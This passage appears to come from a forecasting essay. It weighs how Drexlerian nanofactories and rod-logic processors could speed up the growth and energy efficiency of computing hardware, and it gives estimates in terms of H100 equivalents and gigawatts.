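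Nanofactories would make more difference to chips. A nanofactory that built processors from simple gases would need no lithography machines, quartz crucibles or plants that take three years to build, so the number of computers might grow as fast as the power supply to run them. Computing hardware could therefore surge over five to 20 years without molecular manufacturing, but a surge within months would require something like it, unless AIs can shorten the chip supply chain enormously.

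The processors' energy efficiency might matter even more than how fast factories made them. At January 2026 efficiency, solar panels covering all of Earth's land would power the equivalent of about nine trillion H100s. If Drexler's rod-logic processors worked as calculated, and one of their instructions counted as one H100 operation, they could do the same work on about 530 gigawatts, or 15% of the electricity the world already generates.
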